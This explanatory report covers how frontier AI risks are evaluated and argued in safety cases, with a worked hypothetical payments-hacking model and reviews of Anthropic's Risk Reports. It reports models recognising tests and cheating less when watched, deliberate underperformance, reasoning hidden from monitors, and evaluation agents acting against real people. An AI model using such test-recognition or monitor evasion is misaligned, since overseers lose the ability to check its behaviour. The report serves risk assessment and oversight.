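A test may underestimate what a model can do because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Criminals have months to improve on the testers' methods, so 42 failures by badly equipped testers would be weak evidence that a well-equipped gang would also fail.

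A different problem is that benchmarks can't measure a model's limits precisely when it solves nearly every task, as Astra did on one of OpenAI's hacking tests. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes about half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to reveal the model's limits. A regulator with a 24-hour threshold could not have told with confidence whether the model had crossed it.

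METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Harder tasks thus solve the saturation problem, but they often require human judges, whose standards are harder to reproduce than an automatic score. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

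Task length in hours is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that measures its safety margin below a threshold in hours may have less room than it thinks.

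### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, has become common. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about AISI's December findings. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the figure alone does not show that the test was misleading.

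*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a small experiment. Models were put in an environment that tempted them to cheat, and some runs included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who saw only the runs with that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The pseudonymous researcher calls the work "very tentative", since it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

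Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real use.

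For catastrophic risk, the greater worry is deliberate underperformance, in which a model hides a dangerous ability or behaves well only while someone is testing it. More testing of the same kind does not help. Suppose a developer starts with these illustrative beliefs about its model:

| Possibility | Before testing | After 42 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 83% |
| Unsafe, and fails one test in five | 40% | Almost 0% |
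| Unsafe, but recognises tests and passes them all | 10% | 17% |

The clean tests practically rule out the ordinary unsafe model. They cannot distinguish the safe model from the one that recognises tests, so the probability of the test-recognising model rises from 10% to 17% (0.1/0.6), and another million clean tests would not change it.

The developer needs a different kind of evidence to lower that 17%. It can make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. The developer can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the copy's score then rises sharply, the original may already have had the ability. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring in training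 and use, and with audits that search for misbehaviour, because each method has gaps.

### Less reasoning to read

Evaluators have often caught misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In March 2026, OpenAI still found this reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this could change.

By December, AISI was reporting a clear decline. Without writing anything down, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning unseen could also recognise a test without showing it. AISI also found that recent models are generally better than earlier ones at evading monitors, although long or complicated misbehaviour remains harder to hide. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill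 and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report, says that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

The decline will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers conclude that larger, more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They found that reinforcement learning can add to the effect of better pretraining by giving models more control over what they write. The researchers used imperfect proxies for monitorability, but their conclusion agrees with AISI's results. A developer that relies on written reasoning to rule out deliberate underperformance should therefore check that the method still works for each new model.

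### Watching the risk and the safeguards

After release, the developer can learn from real attackers, who behave differently from testers. It needs control indicators, which track how well the safeguards work, as well as key risk indicators, because either kind can be misleading on its own.

The number of flagged accounts can fall while misuse rises. Suppose the developer's monitoring flags 30 suspicious accounts in March and 15 in June. The developer also has staff imitate criminals, and monitoring catches 60% of these planted accounts in March but only 15% in June. The best estimate of the number of real criminal accounts then doubles, from 30/0.60 = 50 to 15/0.15 = 100. Regularly planting requests might also have revealed the gap in Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers well before eleven months had passed.

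The developer should decide before release which values would make it reconsider. These are illustrative:

| Indicator | Kind | Expected at release | Reopen the decision if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at the payments operator | Risk | About 5 a year | 4 or more in a quarter |
| Attackers of stated skill who get into the replica with unrestricted access to the model | Risk | 40% | Above 50% |
| Testers' attempts that get past the safeguards | Control | None in 42 | Any success that others can repeat |
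| Planted accounts that monitoring catches | Control | 60% | Below 50% |
| Time the operator needs to restore payments in a drill | Control | Under 3 days | 3 days or more |

In the first row, the operator would expect four break-ins a year without the model, and an unprotected model would add 12. Safeguards that let through 7% of attempts would reduce the total to about five a year. If break-ins are independent, such a rule would cause a false alarm in about 4% of quarters when the safeguards work and catch a complete safeguard failure in 57% of quarters. Over a year, it would have about a 96% chance of catching the failure and a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

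That rule is good by statistical standards but slow. Each quarter with failed safeguards adds about 0.035 expected catastrophes, three and a half times the limit for a whole year. So when a control indicator shows that safeguards have failed, the developer can't wait for break-ins to confirm it.

Safety margins provide some protection between checks. Newsroom America reports that METR's original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months. A developer that retested new models every six months would need to stop at about a third of the threshold, because at that pace the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8, between tests. It would need a larger margin where tasks of very different lengths are about equally hard for AI.

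### Which jailbreaks matter

A developer cannot reconsider a release every time someone finds a jailbreak. Software companies have a similar problem with security flaws, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate their severity. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a comparable scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale is based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad its scope is and how easily people can use it. Anthropic had already published a draft of its own severity framework, developed with companies that use its models to secure software.

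In the payments case, a trick that takes an expert all day and produces one mildly useful answer should rate low. A block of text that anyone can paste in to get help with every stage of an attack should rate high, and the developer could restrict the model automatically after such a rating. A common scale would also make it harder for a company to dismiss an embarrassing jailbreak as minor. But severity is only part of risk, which also depends on how many criminals know about the jailbreak. Jackson and colleagues point out that CVSS and similar systems were designed for threats from people, whose abilities change fairly slowly. The same jailbreak could become much more dangerous in a more capable model, so someone would have to rate it again.

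The scale is useful only if people report what they find. AI Frontiers argues that developers need effective channels for outside researchers and that testing should continue after release. Reports can have large consequences. An alleged jailbreak for hacking led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic later made the model available again.

### Reopening a decision

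An incident should also lead to a new decision, with conditions for resuming that people can check. In August 2026, for example, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own hacking evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and said that before resuming them it would tighten limits on internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designs evaluations. By October 1 it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

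The payments developer could do the same by restricting the model's hacking abilities as soon as an indicator passes its limit, and restoring them only after another 42 attempts to break the repaired safeguards have all failed. The testers would have to include the method that caused the failure and new variations on it, since repeating the old tests would mostly show that the old attacks still fail. None of this would work for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall.

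## Building a safety case

The payments developer now has a risk estimate, a limit to compare it with, test results and a list of indicators to watch. A board member would still have to work out whether all this justifies releasing the model. A safety case sets out that reasoning so that others can challenge it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a safety case is an argument about outcomes, so a developer cannot make one just by showing that it followed good practice or used the best available tests. The developer has to explain why the evidence means that the risk is acceptable, and reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

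### From reactors to oil platforms

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In many industries at the time, safety meant following detailed design rules. A company could obey every rule about pipes and valves without asking whether the whole plant was safe, and a series of accidents over the next two decades made this approach hard to defend. The worst in Britain's offshore oil industry was in 1988, when explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator has to show how its platform meets it.

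This division of labour suits AI, because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules for building a safe model. Britain's AISI started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that few studies have tested this, partly because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare.

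### How a case is laid out

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with one claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the 1990s, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard. They differ mostly in vocabulary:

| Part of the case | Name in GSN | Name in CAE | Example from the payments case |
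|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer wants to show | Goal | Claim | The model adds less than 0.01 catastrophes a year |
| Conditions under which it holds | Context | Part of the claim, or a note beside it | Customers use the model only through the developer's servers |
| Why the lower claims support the higher one | Strategy | Argument | The added risk is the sum over every way criminals could get the model's help |
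| Smaller claims | Sub-goals | Sub-claims | The safeguards stop at least 97% of attempts |
| Test results, audits and other facts | Solution | Evidence | 100 attempts by testers, none successful |

The third row is the easiest to leave out. For example, a developer might support the claim "the safeguards work" with 100 test results without explaining why those tests predict what criminals will do.

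Reviewers then look for what engineers call defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the case if true. Some concern the evidence, as when the testers used an old version of the model. Others contradict a claim directly, as when a criminal gets past the safeguards. The hardest to resolve concern the inference from the evidence to the claim. Even if the testers did fail 100 times, the claim may be false because criminals are more skilled than the testers. Recent versions of both notations let engineers draw these doubts on the diagram next to the claims they would undermine. The developer can answer a doubt with more evidence or make a weaker claim. If it can do neither, the doubt stays on the diagram for the decision-maker to see.

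### Cannot, prevented, would not

Researchers proposed three main types of argument that an AI model is safe in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out an influential version in March of that year, and Buhl and colleagues use similar categories.

The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model cannot cause the harm, even if someone asks it to. Most capability thresholds implicitly rely on this argument. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case of this type for an imaginary model that anyone can use online. Its top-level claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in 10 million a year. The developer lists abilities the model would need to do this and presents tests showing that it lacks them. The sketch also allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, plus some extra training. The case expires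 once users could have improved the model beyond these allowances, and the developer then has to write a new one.

The sketch shows the structure well, but its evidence falls far short of supporting its top claim. Expert consultations, tests and red-teaming reports might show that a model probably lacks an ability, but no amount of them would establish a figure like one in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues do not present the case as sound, but their example shows how easily a developer could state an impressive objective and then argue for something much weaker.

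The developer of the payments model can't use this argument, because the model clearly helps criminals to break in. The developer has to argue that safeguards prevent the misuse. In 2025 Clymer and other researchers published an example of such a case. Their hypothetical developer pays testers to get past its safeguards, measures how much effort this takes, and uses the result to model how many attackers would give up. The developer repeats the tests after release, so the estimate changes when somebody finds an easier way past the safeguards. This was an improvement on the 2024 sketches, which mostly treated safety as something to establish once, before release.

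The last argument is that the model would not cause the harm because it has no inclination to. This matters for harms that a model could cause without a person misusing it, such as sabotaging its successor. The evidence comes from the model's behaviour in tests, its training and what researchers find when they examine its internal workings. The behavioural evidence has become less convincing because some models recognise when they are being tested. A developer can also argue that containment and oversight would stop a model from doing serious damage even if it tried.

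### A case for the payments model

The payments developer's top claim is that its model will add less than 0.01 catastrophes a year over the next 12 months, where a catastrophe is an attack on the network that costs more than $1 billion. The claim holds only while customers use the model through the developer's servers, the current safeguards are switched on, and nobody has retrained the model or given it new tools. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

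Without safeguards, the model adds an average of 0.14 catastrophes a year, but a case for release should use the top of the developer's range, which is 0.52 (a rise from 0.02 to 0.54). Suppose the operator has now installed better backups, which halve the chance that a stoppage costs more than $1 billion. The model would then add 0.26. Criminals could get its help in three ways:

| Route | Calculation | Added catastrophes a year |
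|---|---|---|
| They get past working safeguards | 0.26 × 3% | 0.0078 |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards for one day | 0.26 × 1/365 | 0.0007 |
| They steal the model, with a chance of 1 in 200 a year | 0.26 × 1/200 | 0.0013 |
| **Total** | | **0.0098** |

The rule of three gives the 3% in the top row as the upper bound from 100 failed attempts. The 42 attempts in the previous section would have been too few here, because they show only that the safeguards let through less than 7%, and 0.26 × 7% is already 0.018.

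The total is just below the limit, so the developer can make the case if it can support four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model would add at most 0.26 catastrophes a year | The event tree, trials on the replica, recovery drills, police estimates of the number of attempts | The model hid some of its ability, or the tree leaves out a kind of attack |
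| The safeguards stop at least 97% of attempts | 100 attempts by testers, none successful | Criminals find methods that the testers did not try |
| Staff block a published jailbreak within a day | Unannounced drills | A group finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret |
| The chance that someone steals the model is below 1 in 200 a year | A security audit, simulated break-ins | An employee helps the thieves |

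The claim about theft has the least direct evidence, since nobody can observe a rate of 1 in 200 a year at a company a few years old. But the claim that the safeguards stop 97% of attempts is the weakest part of the case, because most of the risk depends on it and attackers try to make it false. If the chance of theft were 1 in 100, the total risk would rise to 0.011, slightly over the limit. If criminals got past the safeguards 10% of the time, the total would rise to 0.028, nearly three times the limit. The developer should therefore spend its next month on better testers before it pays for another security audit.

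A case this tight needs conditions under which the developer must withdraw it. These follow from the sub-claims:

- someone gets past the safeguards with a method that others can repeat, and staff fail to block it within a day;
- one of the other control indicators passes the limit set before release, such as the operator's recovery time;
- someone steals the model;
- the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools;
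- the 12 months run out.

Once the developer withdraws the case, the model counts as unsafe again, and its hacking abilities stay restricted until there is a new case.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

No developer has published a complete safety case of this kind for a frontier model, though Anthropic has come closest. An earlier version of its policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a threshold for AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written as practice, assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with an internal review and a review by METR. When it became hard to tell whether new models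 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic promised to write such reports for its most capable models regardless.

These reports became Risk Reports, which cover several dangers at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February already used numbered claims in its section on sabotage. Its 186-page successor, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, has a section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. This section clearly resembles a safety case. It divides its argument into eight claims, several with sub-claims. One claim, that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, is a "cannot" argument. Others are "would not" arguments, including the claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The section also lists limitations, which serve as defeaters. For example, models may recognise tests more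 often than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic concludes that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" based on four sub-claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It rates the misalignment only "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Whether the stronger conclusion is valid depends on how independent the four are. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and each piece of evidence cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of three. Four independent pieces reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If all four depend on one shared assumption, such as that models behave the same way when they think nobody is watching, they count as little more than one piece, and the chance is still about 25%.

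A Risk Report differs from a safety case most in its top claim. Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks, but it does not set a risk limit in advance that the report must show the models meet. The scope also differs. A Risk Report covers all of the company's public models, and some internal ones, as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Many of those models are already in use, so the report can inform future decisions better than the decisions to release them. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since February. Without a stated limit, a reader can't tell how many more increases the company would accept.

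Still, Anthropic has to describe in its reports any cases where its practice departed from what the previous report described, and discuss what they meant for the level of risk. Most safety cases lack this kind of review, which gives the company a reason to make its new claims accurate.

### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of these documents, with very different access each time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, was based on an unredacted report about Claude Opus 4.6, and METR found the evidence generally clear. The later reviews compare as follows:

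| Review published | Section | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | AI research, February report | Unpublished supporting material and answers to questions | Could redact or veto it |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto it |
| November 2026 | AI research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact it, but METR could disclose that it had |

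METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is the best example so far of a critique of such an argument. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 49% would therefore have given the same answer as those who put it at zero. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%.

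The survey was also biased toward reassuring answers. Staff read in the opening line that it would help decide whether to rule a capability threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic asked the five people whose first answers implied more risk to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with the people whose answers were reassuring. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed the five hard, but following up with them alone could only shift the result toward lower risk.

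METR objected more fundamentally to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was very low because the model could not fully automate research. AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction, so the conclusion would not follow even if every answer in the survey were right. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, so the report would have failed as a safety case. A regulator who relies on such a report needs its argument to be sound, since a future reviewer may not have a better argument for the same conclusion.

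Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but reviewers who see only the risk report can check whether its claims follow from its evidence and must trust the evidence itself.

Anthropic requires an outside review only if its models have crossed the AI research threshold and the public report omits information that a reader would need. Anthropic says its models have not crossed the threshold, so these reviews have been voluntary. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, but Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report. That report also includes a review by Claude. A model may well find mistakes in an argument about its own safety, but under Anthropic's policy, analysts should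 consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence once it does much of the research behind risk assessments.

### Investigating instead of checking

METR has since moved further from the safety case. Under the approach it set out in October 2026, METR can disclose whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. It also starts from its own questions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three subjects for an investigation inside a company:

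- what its internal incidents reveal about its models' behaviour, and whether training may be hiding evidence of something worse;
- whether its AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
- how much AI is speeding up its research.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning behind this kind of work in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify and that no company's claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor who checked them would be checking the wrong thing. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and readers could judge how good the investigators are.

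She is probably right about loss of control, where nobody knows which sub-claims a good case would need. The payments developer is in a better position, because it can say what its model must not do and test most of the steps on a replica. An investigation also ends with findings, and somebody still needs a claim and a limit to decide whether those findings justify continuing. The two methods can be combined if investigators look for defeaters and the developer has to answer them.

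### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years, and it should have exposed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that producing the case had become a paperwork exercise. When BAE presented the work as finished, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified.

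Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod's independent adviser, the technology company QinetiQ, approved the work without examining it properly. So reviewers need more than formal independence. Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company, and its policy says that reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for their success. The right to publish criticism matters at least as much, and until this autumn METR needed Anthropic's consent to publish it.

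Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made a more basic objection in 2011. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Anthropic's survey is a mild example of this bias, because Anthropic sent follow-up questions only to respondents whose answers were inconvenient.

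Haddon-Cave had suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" for a similar reason, and Clymer and colleagues later proposed that a second team write a risk case against each AI safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that they were meant to replace safety cases. These seem weak reasons not to try the proposal. The payments developer would benefit from paying a team to prove that criminals can get past its safeguards, under any name.

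Stating confidence explicitly also makes it harder for an author to hide a weak step. If the payments developer is 95% confident in each of its four sub-claims, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81%. The developer may still release the model, but the board would know that some part of the argument has about a one in five chance of being wrong, which a diagram of ticked boxes would not show.

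### Do AI researchers misread the method?

In a paper presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the practice. Buhl, Clymer and others justify using safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. That justification fails if their version leaves out what made the method work in those industries.

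Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly write about the moment of release, when a developer tests a finished model and argues that nothing bad happened. Engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test record without crashes is only part of the safety case. An AI developer could make similar decisions early on, for instance by changing the training to limit what a model learns about weapons.

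They also find mistakes in the arguments themselves. One published template for a safety case about hacking includes evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also reject another paper's idea that a company's culture matters only for less capable models, because a system's safety depends more on the people running it as the system becomes more dangerous and opaque.

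Most of this criticism is fair, and some of it applies to the payments case, which begins with a finished model. Had the developer written the case's top claim before training, it might have decided not to train the model so heavily to find software flaws. But AI developers have no blueprint to reason from, as aircraft designers do, so their safety cases will have to rely more on tests after training. The criticism of the literature is also a little too broad, since Buhl and colleagues mention that some industries start the case before development and update it throughout a system's life.

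The York researchers want hazard analysis and risk management to come before the argument, and Touzet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They warn that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because its author sets out to support a claim and does not try to map every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They would use the risk model as evidence in the case. The payments case depends on such evidence, because without the estimate of 0.26, the developer would know that its safeguards let through less than 3% of attempts but not whether that was low enough.

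A case built this way also has the same gaps as the risk model. The event tree covers only attacks that stop the network, so the calculation leaves out the theft of payments. Anthropic's August report addresses this problem with a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient". The payments developer needs a similar claim. Until it can support one, it should limit the top claim to outages and tell the board that it has not assessed theft.
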